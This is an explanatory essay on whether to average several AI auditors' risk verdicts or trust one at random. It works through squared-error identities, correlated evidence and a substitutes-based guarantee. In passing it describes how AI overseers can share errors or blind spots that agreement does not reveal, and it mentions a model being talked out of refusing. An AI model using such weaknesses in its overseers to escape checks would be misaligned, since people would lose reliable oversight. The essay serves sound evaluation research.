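# Averaging AI auditors' verdicts or trusting one at random when their evidence overlaps

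## What is being compared when several auditors test one AI system

In an AI audit, a person, a team or another AI model tests an AI system and reports how risky it is. The verdict may be a number, such as the probability that the system would help a criminal succeed, or a plain yes or no. When several auditors examine the same system, their verdicts often differ, and whoever has to act on them needs a single judgement. The obvious way to get one is to average the verdicts. Most of the theory about averaging comes from research on forecasters in general, where people have long studied whether the average is better than one forecaster's judgement and how that advantage changes when the forecasters all saw much the same evidence.

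*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small workshop in which cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with help from a hypothetical language model. They were told only the hardest puzzle the model could solve in Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. For comparison, the organisers put the group's chance of success without any model at 25%. One puzzle, Unbreakable, requires the solver to slip a command past input restrictions in the programming language Python, and the fastest human team took about two hours to solve it. When this was the hardest puzzle the model could solve, five experts gave first estimates of 40%, 30%, 50%, 30% and 30%. The experts had no model to test, so they were auditors only in a loose sense, but anyone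 who had to act on their estimates would be in the same position as a regulator with five audit reports.

### Averaging, picking at random and picking the best

Averaging the five numbers gives 36%. The alternative rule, called the random auditor, picks one of the five auditors with equal probability and adopts that auditor's verdict. It gives 30% with probability 3/5, 40% with probability 1/5, and 50% with probability 1/5.

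A decision-maker who hires one auditor without being able to tell which is best has more or less chosen at random. A random auditor is therefore a fair baseline, since it represents what the client would have had without paying for a panel. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, use it as the benchmark that any method of combining forecasts has to beat. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, define a crowd as wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than that of one member drawn at random. They also allow some members to be more likely to be drawn than others, which would describe a client with some skill at hiring good auditors. A simple average does not always beat that client's choice, but some weighted average always does.

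The best auditor is a harder baseline, and one can usually identify that auditor only in hindsight. If the true probability in the malware case were 30%, three of the experts would have been exactly right and the average would have missed by 6 points. At 50%, a different expert would have been the most accurate, and at 36%, the average would have beaten all five. The model was hypothetical, so no one can determine the true probability.

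In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, a summary of research on small groups, Soll (2013) reported that people are often sceptical of averaging and prefer to follow one perceived expert. This often makes their judgments less accurate, although it can sometimes work well. People may prefer the expert partly because they misunderstand how averaging affects error. In the experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, many participants believed that averaging two people's estimates is no more accurate than relying on a typical one of the pair, which is false whenever one estimate is too high and the other too low. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a weighted average is almost always preferable to trying to pick the best member of a group, unless one can identify that member with certainty.

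All of this assumes that the verdicts estimate the same thing, but often they don't. Outside assessors of AI systems use different threat models (assumptions about who would do harm, and how), scoring rules and test procedures, which according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) can make comparisons between their results "difficult or meaningless". Even in the malware workshop, where everyone had the same written question, the experts wondered whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time, and they answered on slightly different assumptions. It isn't clear what an average of answers to different questions would estimate.

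### How to score a verdict

The usual measure is squared error, the square of the gap between the verdict and the truth. Suppose the true probability in the malware case is 30%. The average verdict of 36% is off by 6 percentage points, so its squared error is 36. Three of the five auditors have a squared error of 0, one has 100 and one has 400, so the expected squared error of an auditor picked at random is 100.

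The average comes out ahead even though it is never exactly right here, while the random auditor is exactly right 60% of the time. This happens because squaring makes a 20-point miss count four times as much as a 10-point miss. If we measured the plain size of the gap instead, the two rules would tie at 6 points. Davis-Stober and colleagues warn that other measures of accuracy can change their conclusions. A good reason to use squared error anyway is that it rewards an auditor for reporting an honest estimate, since the report with the lowest expected squared error is the expected value of the truth.

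An audit is also worth something only to the extent that it improves on what people already knew. The prior is the best estimate before any auditor has reported. In Neyman and Roughgarden's opening example, three machine-learning models forecast next year's growth of the US economy at 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, and the prior is the historical average of 3%. (The 25% in the malware workshop is not quite a prior, since it describes an attacker who has no model.)

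An auditor is calibrated if the expected true value, given the reported number, equals that number. For example, across all the cases where a calibrated auditor reports 40%, the true values average 40%. Calibration does not require knowing much, since an auditor who always reports the prior is also calibrated.

Pooled evidence is everything the auditors know between them, as if one mind held it all and understood how the pieces fit together. No real decision-maker has it, because verdicts leave out most of what went into them. It serves as the ceiling. The approximation ratio measures how far a rule gets from the prior towards that ceiling:

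approximation ratio = (prior's expected squared error − rule's expected squared error) ÷ (prior's expected squared error − pooled evidence's expected squared error)

A small calculation, which Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, sets up with coin flips, shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in either one third or two thirds of its runs, and before any test the two possibilities are equally likely. The prior is then 50%. Two auditors each watch one run, and not the same one. A calibrated auditor who sees a violation reports 55.6%, and one who sees none reports 44.4%. Someone who knew the results of both runs would say 60% after two violations, 40% after none and 50% after one. With errors in squared percentage points:

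| Estimate | Expected squared error | Improvement on the prior | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 277.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random auditor | 246.9 | 30.9 | 0.56 |
| Average of the two | 233.2 | 44.6 | 0.80 |
| Pooled evidence | 222.2 | 55.6 | 1 |

The average falls short of the ceiling because it is not extreme enough. When both auditors see a violation, each reports 55.6%, so their average is also 55.6%, although the two violations together justify 60%.

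The same example shows why calibration matters. An auditor who sees one violation and jumps to 67% has an expected squared error of about 370, which is worse than the 277.8 of a client who stayed at 50% without an audit.

### Evidence that repeats and evidence that combines

How much the average can recover depends on how the auditors' pieces of evidence relate to each other. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, describe this relationship with the terms "complements" and "substitutes", borrowed from the economics of goods. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, illustrate both terms with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella.

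Pieces of evidence are substitutes if each adds less when more of the others are already known. For example, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds both help to predict rain, but each is probably less useful to someone who already has the other.

Complements are pieces of evidence that each add more once the others are known. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which the air's moisture starts to condense) tend to be complements. Either reading alone is a weak predictor of rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

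When auditors hold complementary evidence, their verdicts alone can be uninformative. Suppose a company has shipped one of two safety filters, and exactly one of the two is broken. One auditor learns which filter the company shipped, and another learns which filter is broken. Even if both work flawlessly, each can report only a 50% chance that the product is unsafe. Averaging their verdicts or picking one at random also gives 50%, so both rules have an approximation ratio of zero, even though the auditors could determine whether the product is safe by sharing what they learned. In Neyman and Roughgarden's version, two experts each see a random bit and estimate whether the bits differ. No method of combining their forecasts improves on the prior, because the forecasts are the same whatever the bits are.

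### What "overlap" can mean

People who worry that auditors' work overlaps may have any of three problems in mind, and the remedies differ.

Overlap in the strict sense is common evidence, meaning evidence that two or more auditors both hold. The experts in the malware workshop had nearly all their evidence in common, because everyone read the same file about each puzzle, but they still disagreed. The organisers had split them into two groups, and the first estimates for Unbreakable averaged 40% in one and 30% in the other. In discussion, the group with the higher average reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real malware work, which is messier. AI auditors can also disagree about the same evidence. Three AI models judged the same 5,000 responses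 against OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% as problematic. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) attributes most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the rules rather than to oversights. Disagreement is therefore a weak sign that auditors have different evidence.

A shared blind spot is a relevant fact about the system that no auditor's evidence reveals. If the lower group was right, the workshop had one, because no puzzle file could show how the model would cope with the many connected problems of a real attack. Ten more experts with the same file would not have helped. But a blind spot need not cause a mistake, since an auditor who knows that the evidence is thin can stay close to the prior and remain calibrated.

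A shared error is the same mistaken judgement by several auditors on the same item. It can arise from common evidence, but also from similar training or habits of thought. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for yes-or-no verdicts in which two AI overseers accept the same false claim. In their example, if one overseer accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are unrelated, and as many as 5% when the errors coincide. A client who treats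 agreement as reassurance gets no warning of these shared errors.

Auditors can belong to different institutions, have no financial stake in the result and still have all three problems. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies and then averaged the grades. The index grades companies rather than models, but it is structured like an audit panel. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, which protects against bought verdicts, but it gave them the same grading sheets, so their evidence was largely the same. The sheets relied mainly on public information, and companies rarely disclose some facts, such as what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the whole panel had the same blind spot. The institute also couldn't verify individual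 company claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. If a report was false, every reviewer who relied on it was liable to make the same error.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who recommends averaging auditors' verdicts could be claiming any of three things.

The weakest claim is that averaging the auditors' verdicts gives an expected squared error no higher than trusting one auditor chosen at random. This follows from algebra, without any assumption about the evidence, so it holds even if the auditors are badly calibrated or have all copied from one another.

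A stronger claim is that the average always captures at least a fixed share of what the auditors know together, meaning that its approximation ratio never falls below some positive number. This is false in general, because the ratio is zero for the two safety filters. The claim needs an assumption that rules out such cases, and Neyman and Roughgarden prove a guarantee of this kind for auditors whose evidence is substitutable in a suitably strict sense.

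Most clients presumably want the average to be close to the truth, and neither of the other claims guarantees that. In the example of the two watched runs, even the pooled evidence removes only a fifth of the prior's expected squared error. If both auditors had watched the same run, their verdicts would always match, and the average would exactly equal the estimate from the pooled evidence. The approximation ratio would rise from 0.80 to 1, but the average's expected squared error would also rise, from 233.2 to 246.9, so a high ratio can simply mean that the pooled evidence reveals little.

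When evaluators share similar biases, averaging their verdicts reduces random noise much more than it reduces bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging cuts their random noise to 0.29 times that of a single evaluator, but it reduces bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 evaluators with unrelated biases would. The panel is therefore much more consistent than any one member but almost as biased. Davis-Stober and colleagues found a milder version of this when they re-analysed a sports-betting experiment whose participants made systematically biased predictions. The crowd did better than its individual members in every condition, but its predictions were still not particularly accurate.

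## Why the average never does worse than a random auditor in squared error

If the true probability in the malware workshop was 30%, an expert picked at random had an expected squared error of 100, and the average of the five had a squared error of 36. If the true probability was 80%, all five experts were far too low, and the errors were 2,000 for the random expert and 1,936 for the average. The average's error is 64 lower in both cases, and a short piece of algebra shows that it would be 64 lower for any other true value.

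### The identity

Take two auditors whose verdicts miss the truth by a and b, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Their average misses by (a + b)/2, and multiplying out both sides confirms that

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4

The left side is the squared error of the average, and the first term on the right is the expected squared error of a random auditor. The subtracted term is a square, so it cannot be negative, and the average therefore cannot do worse than the random auditor. The truth cancels out of a − b, leaving the difference between the two verdicts.

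The same holds for k auditors. Let e₁, …, eₖ be their errors and ē the mean of those errors, which is the error of the average verdict.

1. Squaring each gap eᵢ − ē and adding up the squares gives Σ(eᵢ − ē)² = Σeᵢ² − kē².
2. Dividing by k and rearranging gives ē² = (1/k)Σeᵢ² − (1/k)Σ(eᵢ − ē)².
3. The sum of (eᵢ − eⱼ)² over all pairs of auditors equals k times Σ(eᵢ − ē)², so the last term in step 2 is 1/k² times the sum over pairs.

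In words:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the auditors − (1/k²) × sum of squared differences between verdicts, over all pairs

Neyman and Roughgarden begin the proof of their theorem on averaging with this pairwise form. The form holds in every case, so it also holds in expectation over many cases.

A random auditor's verdict is a random number whose mean is the average verdict. Picking an auditor at random therefore amounts to taking the average and adding noise, which raises the expected squared error by the noise's variance. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) treats this equality as a special case of the bias-variance decomposition, the standard way of splitting expected squared error into a systematic part and a random part.

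### Three verdicts and a known truth

Suppose three auditors report that a model breaks a safety rule in 20%, 50% and 65% of its runs. The developer runs the model many thousands of times and finds that the true rate is 40%. The auditors' errors are −20, +10 and +25 points. The squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, with a mean of 375. The average verdict is 45%, which is off by 5 points and has a squared error of 25.

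The three pairs of verdicts differ by 30, 45 and 15 points. The squared differences add up to 3,150, and dividing by k² = 9 gives 350. This agrees with the identity, since 375 − 350 = 25.

If the true rate had been 90%, all three auditors would have been too low. The random auditor's expected squared error would have been 2,375 and the average's 2,025. Averaging would still have reduced the error by 350, but that would have been only 15% of the random auditor's error instead of 93%.

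### From neural networks to the "diversity prediction theorem"

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for groups of neural networks whose outputs are averaged. They called the disagreement term the ambiguity. They credited several people with having already noticed that the average does at least as well as the typical member. The ambiguity interested them because it gives the exact size of that advantage and can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

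They used this to train five networks to reproduce a simple wave. At each step they looked at 800 possible training examples and added the one on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned the wave better this way than from randomly chosen examples. An audit client might likewise order further tests where the auditors' verdicts differ most.

Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, brought the identity to a wider audience and calls it the diversity prediction theorem. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, applied it to seven analysts' predictions of when each of the top dozen players would be picked in the 2005 draft of American football's professional league. The analysts' squared errors, summed over the twelve players, ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. The disagreement term was 102.9, so the averaged prediction had a squared error of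 34.4, lower than any analyst's. Page's slides *Leveraging Diversity* apply the identity to a famous collection of guesses at the weight of a steer. The guesses had a mean squared error of 2,956.0 and a disagreement of 2,955.4, so the squared error of their average was 0.6. The typical guess was off by about 54 pounds and the average by less than one.

Increasing the disagreement among auditors also changes their individual errors. Page therefore reads too much into the equation in calling it a "mathematical fact" that diversity matters just as much as individual ability. If the auditor who reported 65% in the example above had reported 95%, the disagreement term would have risen from 350 to 950, but the mean squared error would have risen even more, from 375 to 1,175. The average's squared error would have risen from 25 to 225, so the more diverse panel is worse. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom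 of LLM Crowds*, defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not mere spread among the estimates.

The essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects that the identity is true of any numbers, so it is no evidence that a panel knows anything. It would hold just as well if someone weighed the experts and used their weights in pounds as forecasts of the oil price in dollars.

### What a client can work out from the verdicts alone

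The result holds for any numbers, wherever they come from, so it needs no assumption about the auditors or their evidence. It covers even the overconfident auditor who jumps to 67% after one violation. That auditor does worse than no audit, with an expected squared error of about 370 compared with 278 for the prior. If two such auditors each watch a different run, the average of their verdicts has an expected squared error of 247, which is better than no audit and exactly the same as for one calibrated auditor.

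A client can calculate the gain from averaging as soon as the reports arrive, because it depends only on the verdicts. In the malware workshop the gain was 64, and that figure is certain even though nobody can learn the true probability. When all the auditors report the same number, the gain is zero. Krogh and Vedelsby make the same point about neural networks, noting that a million identical networks contain no more information than one.

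The auditors' mean squared error must also be at least as large as the disagreement term, because the average's squared error cannot be negative. The five malware experts therefore had a root-mean-square error of at least 8 points, whatever the truth was. Low disagreement, however, does not imply small errors. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes for AI judges, an error that all of them share creates no disagreement.

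Krogh and Vedelsby proved their version for weighted averages too, so it covers a client with some skill at picking auditors. Suppose the truth is 30%, one auditor reports 30% and another 50%, and the client has a 90% chance of hiring the better one. The client's expected squared error is then 40. The plain average of 40% has a squared error of 100, which is worse. But an average weighted by the hiring chances is 32%, with a squared error of only 4. Whatever the hiring chances, the average weighted by them never does worse than hiring one auditor with those chances, which explains the result of Davis-Stober and colleagues on weighted averages.

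### How overlap shrinks the gain

When auditors hold much the same evidence, their verdicts tend to move together, so the verdicts differ less and averaging them helps less. To calculate the gain from averaging, assume that all k auditors are calibrated, that their verdicts have the same variance s² across cases, and that every pair of auditors has the same forecast correlation r. The results below are calculated from the identity under these assumptions, not measured on a real panel.

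For a calibrated auditor, the prior's expected squared error equals the auditor's own expected squared error plus the expected squared distance between the verdict and the prior. Neyman and Roughgarden call this the Pythagorean theorem. A calibrated auditor's improvement on the prior therefore equals the variance of the auditor's verdicts, s². In the example of the two watched runs, each calibrated verdict lies 5.56 points above or below the prior, so the variance is 5.56², or 30.9, which is the improvement that a random auditor achieved there.

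The gain from averaging comes on top. Two verdicts with the same mean, variance s² and correlation r have an expected squared difference of 2s²(1 − r). There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected gain is

(1/k²) × k(k − 1)/2 × 2s²(1 − r) = (1 − 1/k)(1 − r)s²

Adding the random auditor's s² and then dividing by s² gives

average's improvement on the prior ÷ random auditor's improvement = 1 + (1 − 1/k)(1 − r)

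The formula matches the result for the two watched runs. The auditors saw different runs of the same model, so their verdicts have a correlation of 1/9. The formula then gives a factor of 1.444, and 1.444 × 30.9 = 44.6, which is what the average achieved. If both auditors watch the same run, the correlation r and the factor are both 1, and the panel does no better than one of its members.

| Number of auditors | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
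|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Limit for very large panels | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The factor depends much more on the correlation between forecasts than on the number of auditors. At a correlation of 0.9, going from two auditors to a thousand raises the factor from 1.05 to just under 1.1. With two auditors at a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.25. A client choosing between equally good auditors should therefore prefer two who work from different evidence to any number who share most of it.

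The factor is always below 2. It equals 2 − [r + (1 − r)/k], where the bracketed part is the variance of the average verdict as a fraction of one auditor's variance. *Decision System Engineering* uses the same expression for the bias and noise that survive averaging. The factor could reach 2 only if this fraction were zero, which would mean that the average verdict was the same in every case. That can't happen when the auditors are calibrated and know anything about the cases, because a constant verdict can't improve on the prior. When r is positive, the fraction also can't fall below r, however large the panel, so the factor stays under 2 − r.

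Davis-Stober and colleagues found that a crowd's advantage over its members is largest when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, not when they are independent. That is probably hard to arrange in an audit, since competent auditors of the same system will all tend to report more risk when it is more dangerous.

Auditors' forecasts can be highly correlated because the auditors are all nearly right. Suppose two calibrated auditors each remove 90% of the prior's expected squared error. Their average cannot remove more than 100%, so it removes at most 1.11 times as much as either does alone, and the formula then implies a forecast correlation of at least 0.78. Auditors who have all read the same limited evidence can have the same correlation, and averaging improves on a single auditor by the same small factor in both cases.

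Correlation between AI forecasters can matter in practice. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five language models forecast 113 yes-or-no events and searched for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among them. They scored the averages on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best team combined four of the models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but excluding it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that excluding either lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. The study used few questions and reported no confidence intervals, so the order of the contributions is more reliable than their exact size.

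### What the identity leaves open

The identity gives the difference between the two errors but not the size of either. A gain of 350 was nearly all of the random auditor's error when the true rate was 40% and a small part of it when the true rate was 90%, and a client who sees only the three verdicts can't tell which case applies.

The average doesn't always beat the best auditor. It beats a particular auditor only if the disagreement term is larger than the amount by which that auditor's squared error falls below the panel's mean. In the football draft, the best analyst's squared error was 62.3 below the mean and the disagreement was 102.9, so the average won. In the malware workshop, if the truth was 30%, the best experts' squared error was 100 below the mean and the disagreement was 64, so the average lost to them. Page also warns that a crowd will not always beat every one of its members.

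The result also depends on how one measures error. It extends to any convex loss, meaning one where each further point of error costs at least as much as the point before. With a loss that flattens out as errors grow, it can reverse. The essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* imagines a professor who deducts the square root of each student's miss from the student's grade, after announcing that the whole class has missed in the same direction. The students would then do better on average by keeping their own answers than by all handing in the class average. The same happens to the auditors who reported 20%, 50% and 65% if the true rate is 10%:

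| Measure of error | Random auditor (expected) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1,575 | 1,225 |
| Size of the miss | 35 | 35 |
| Square root of the miss | 5.63 | 5.92 |

Square-root loss roughly fits a client for whom any serious error is almost as bad as a huge one. Even with this loss, averaging can help when some auditors overestimate and others underestimate. If the true rate is 40%, the average has a loss of 2.24, compared with 4.21 for the random auditor.

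The average also never does worse than a random auditor under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, because that score is convex. The exact split into error and disagreement carries over only if the verdicts are combined differently. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives the combining rule from the loss, which gives the ordinary average for squared error. A majority vote on yes-or-no verdicts has no such guarantee and can be wrong more often than an auditor picked at random.

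## The guarantee for auditors whose evidence is substitutable

Averaging never does worse than a random auditor in expected squared error, but this guarantees little if a random auditor captures almost nothing of what the panel knows. With the two safety filters, for example, both rules have an approximation ratio of zero. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a condition on the evidence that rules out such cases but still allows auditors' work to overlap in many ways. Under their condition, projective substitutes, averaging two auditors' verdicts achieves at least 70.6% of the improvement that pooling their evidence would bring. For five auditors, averaging guarantees 33.6%, while a random auditor guarantees only 20%.

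### What the auditors know and what the client sees

The model starts with a list of possible states of the world and a probability for each. The state determines the quantity Y that the client wants to estimate, such as the share of runs in which an AI system breaks a safety rule. It also determines what each auditor observes, called the auditor's signal. A signal can be one test result or a year of logs. The states, their probabilities, the signals and Y make up an information structure.

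Each auditor knows the whole structure but sees only one signal, and reports the expected value of Y given that signal. The client sees the k verdicts and nothing else, not even the prior. (A client who does know the prior can do better by extremizing, which means moving the average further away from it.)

A client who knew the structure could work out the best response to every set of verdicts, but that response depends on the structure. If two auditors both report 60% after reading the same log, the right answer is 60%, but if they ran separate tests and the prior was 50%, it is probably higher. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore consider a class of structures and score each rule by its lowest approximation ratio across the class. Most earlier work of this kind assumed one family of structures, such as normally distributed signals, and found the best rule for that family.

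The truth itself drops out of this score. The verdicts can't contain anything that the pooled evidence lacks, so the approximation ratio also equals

1 − (expected squared distance from the rule's answer to the pooled estimate) ÷ (expected squared distance from the prior to the pooled estimate)

where the pooled estimate is the expected value of Y given all the signals. A guarantee about the ratio therefore offers no protection against a shared blind spot.

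### Two bits that defeat every rule

In the earlier example, two auditors each see one random bit, and Y is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match (the XOR, or "exclusive or", function). Both auditors always report 1/2, so no rule for combining their reports can improve on the prior, which has an expected squared error of 1/4. Someone who saw both bits would have an error of zero.

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, describe the same difficulty in terms of regret, the extra expected squared error compared with someone who has the pooled evidence. For two experts who forecast a yes-or-no event, with no restriction on their evidence, the lowest worst-case regret is exactly 1/4. A client can achieve it by ignoring the experts and always answering 50%. But if the experts' signals are independent of each other once the outcome is fixed, a rule that combines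 their log odds keeps the regret below 0.0226. Independence is a strong assumption for auditors of the same system, so Neyman and Roughgarden wanted a condition that would allow overlap.

### What diminishing returns guarantee

The natural candidate is the idea of substitutes. Chen and Waggoner made it precise in several ways, and the simplest is weak substitutes. Let V(A) be the reduction in expected squared error, relative to the prior, that the pooled evidence of a group of auditors A would give. The evidence is weak substitutes if, for every group A, every larger group B that contains A, and every auditor i,

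V(A + i) − V(A) ≥ V(B + i) − V(B)

Under this condition, an auditor's evidence adds at least as much to a small group as to a larger group that contains the small one. If two auditors both see the answer, the second adds nothing to the first, and the condition holds. It fails with XOR, because either auditor alone adds nothing to the prior but adds 1/4 to the other auditor's evidence.

Weak substitutes are enough to guarantee that a random auditor has an approximation ratio of at least 1/k. The proof takes three steps.

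1. Bring the auditors together one at a time. By the condition, auditor j adds no more to the group already assembled than to an empty group, which is V(j).
2. Adding up these contributions gives V(everyone) ≤ V(1) + V(2) + … + V(k).
3. A random auditor's expected improvement on the prior is the mean of V(1), …, V(k), so it is at least V(everyone)/k.

The average does at least as well as the random auditor, so it also has a ratio of at least 1/k. Weak substitutes alone can't guarantee a higher ratio.

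### How complements hide behind diminishing returns

Neyman and Roughgarden show this with secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into pieces so that any r of them reveal it and any r − 1 reveal nothing about it. For r = 2, suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each auditor learns one other point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with any height. Larger values of r need curves of higher degree, and a special kind of arithmetic ensures that fewer than r points reveal nothing.

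In their example, Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and r is a random whole number from 1 to k, which all the auditors know. A group of n auditors can recover Y if r is at most n, which has probability n/k. Each additional auditor therefore adds 1/k to the value of the group's evidence. Because this gain never increases, the auditors' evidence satisfies the definition of weak substitutes. But the client sees only the verdicts, and unless r = 1, no auditor alone knows anything about Y, so they all report 0. No rule can therefore have an approximation ratio above 1/k.

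With two auditors, this amounts to a coin flip that decides whether both know the answer or each holds one input to a function like XOR, whose output is the answer. The second auditor is useless in the first case and indispensable in the second. On average, the second auditor adds as much as the first, and the definition of weak substitutes depends only on averages.

The same problem can arise without any random choice of r. Chen and Waggoner describe two signals that each contain the same bit and one half of an XOR puzzle. In audit terms, suppose two auditors both find the same fault, and each also holds a clue about a second fault that means nothing without the other's clue. If the two faults matter equally and occur independently, the evidence counts as weak substitutes under squared error, even though the clues are complementary. The verdicts reflect only the shared fault, so no rule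 can achieve a ratio above 1/2.

### Projective substitutes

Neyman and Roughgarden strengthen the definition by looking at how well groups of auditors can predict each other's estimates. Let Y(B) be the best estimate of Y from the evidence of group B, and let Y(B→A) be the best prediction of Y(B) that group A could make from its own evidence. The evidence is projective substitutes if, for all groups A and B and every auditor i,

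E[(Y(B) − Y(B→A))²] ≥ E[(Y(B + i) − Y(B + i → A + i))²]

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose auditor i shares all of their evidence with both groups. The condition requires that group A then predict the new estimate of group B at least as well as it predicted the old one. If B contains A, this is just another way of writing weak substitutes. The stronger definition also covers groups that don't contain each other, such as two separate auditors.

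The secret-sharing example fails this test. With two auditors, the first can predict the second's verdict exactly, because either both know Y or both report 0. The left side is therefore zero when A is the first auditor and B the second. If i is the first auditor and shares their evidence with the second, the second always knows Y, but half of the time the first still doesn't, so the right side is 1/2.

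Neyman and Roughgarden give a small example that passes. In audit terms, suppose two auditors each examine a different component of a system for a serious fault, and Y is the number of faulty components:

| | Auditor 2 finds no fault | Auditor 2 finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 finds no fault | Y = 0, probability 0.3 | Y = 1, probability 0.2 |
| Auditor 1 finds a fault | Y = 1, probability 0.2 | Y = 2, probability 0.3 |

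The prior is 1. An auditor who finds no fault thinks there is a 40% chance that the other component has one, and reports 0.4. An auditor who finds a fault reports 1.6.

To check the condition, let A be auditor 1 and B be auditor 2. If auditor 1 has found no fault, auditor 2 will report 0.4 with probability 0.6 and 1.6 with probability 0.4. Auditor 1's best prediction of that verdict is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.88. The prediction is off by 0.48 with probability 0.6 and by 0.72 with probability 0.4, so its expected squared error is 0.3456. By symmetry, the error is the same if auditor 1 has found a fault. Now suppose auditor 1 shares their result with auditor 2, who can then count the faults exactly. Auditor 1 is still unsure about one component, so their prediction of that count has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is lower than 0.3456, as the condition requires, and the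 condition also holds for the other combinations of groups.

The prior's expected squared error here is 0.6. A random auditor reduces it by 0.36, for an approximation ratio of 0.6. The average is exactly right when the auditors disagree and off by 0.4 when they agree, so its ratio is 0.84.

### Which kinds of overlap qualify

Neyman shows that a large class of overlapping evidence satisfies the projective substitutes condition. Suppose that Y is a sum of independent pieces and that any group of auditors may hold any piece. One piece might be known to everyone, another to auditors 2 and 5, and a third only to auditor 4. Evidence of this form always satisfies the condition. The error that group A makes in predicting group B's estimate comes entirely from pieces that someone in B holds and nobody in A does. Adding auditor i to both groups can remove pieces from this list but cannot add any.

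As with the two watched runs, overlap raises the approximation ratio here but leaves the client worse off. If two equally informed auditors share no evidence, the average has a ratio of 0.75. If half of each auditor's evidence, measured by variance, is shared with the other, the ratio rises to 0.83. But if each auditor alone would reduce the expected squared error by 1, then with this overlap averaging their verdicts reduces it by 1.25 instead of 1.5, and pooling their evidence reduces it by 1.5 instead of 2.

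Evidence about faults that interact often does not meet the condition. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it knows how to make a pathogen and a user can also talk it out of refusing to help. Each has an independent 50% probability, so the prior probability of danger is 25%. A separate auditor tests for each, and reports a 50% probability of danger if the test finds a problem and 0% if it doesn't. If both tests find problems, the model is certainly dangerous, but the average report is only 50%. Over all cases, the average has an approximation ratio of 0.5 and a random auditor has one of 0.33, both below the guarantees for two auditors.

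If the client had asked how many of the two problems the model has, the same findings would have satisfied projective substitutes, and the average would have had a ratio of 0.75. Chen and Waggoner found that this dependence on the question is hard to avoid, because signals are substitutes for every decision only in more or less trivial cases. An audit client therefore can't tell from the auditors' methods alone whether their evidence is substitutable.

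### Why the average beats the random auditor's guarantee

Under projective substitutes, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the average of k verdicts has an approximation ratio of at least

2/k − 1/k² − (k − 1) / (2k(2k − 1 + √(3k² − 3k + 1)))

For large panels this is about 1.866/k, compared with 1/k for a random auditor. Averaging helps a lot when the verdicts differ widely. If they are close together, the condition implies that each auditor has a good part of the panel's information, so even a random auditor does well.

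Suppose two auditors are equally accurate, and the units are scaled so that their pooled evidence improves on the prior by 1. Let s² be the improvement from one auditor alone, and let r be the correlation between their forecasts.

1. The expected squared distance from auditor 1's verdict to the pooled estimate is 1 − s², the part of the improvement that auditor 1 misses.
2. Auditor 1 can predict auditor 2's verdict with an expected squared error of at most s²(1 − r²), which is the error of the best straight-line prediction.
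3. By projective substitutes, the distance in step 1 can't exceed auditor 1's error in predicting auditor 2. So 1 − s² ≤ s²(1 − r²), which means that s² is at least 1/(2 − r²).
4. Averaging two verdicts multiplies the random auditor's improvement by (3 − r)/2, so the average's ratio is at least (3 − r)/(2(2 − r²)).

| Forecast correlation | Lowest possible ratio, random auditor | Lowest possible ratio, average |
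|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

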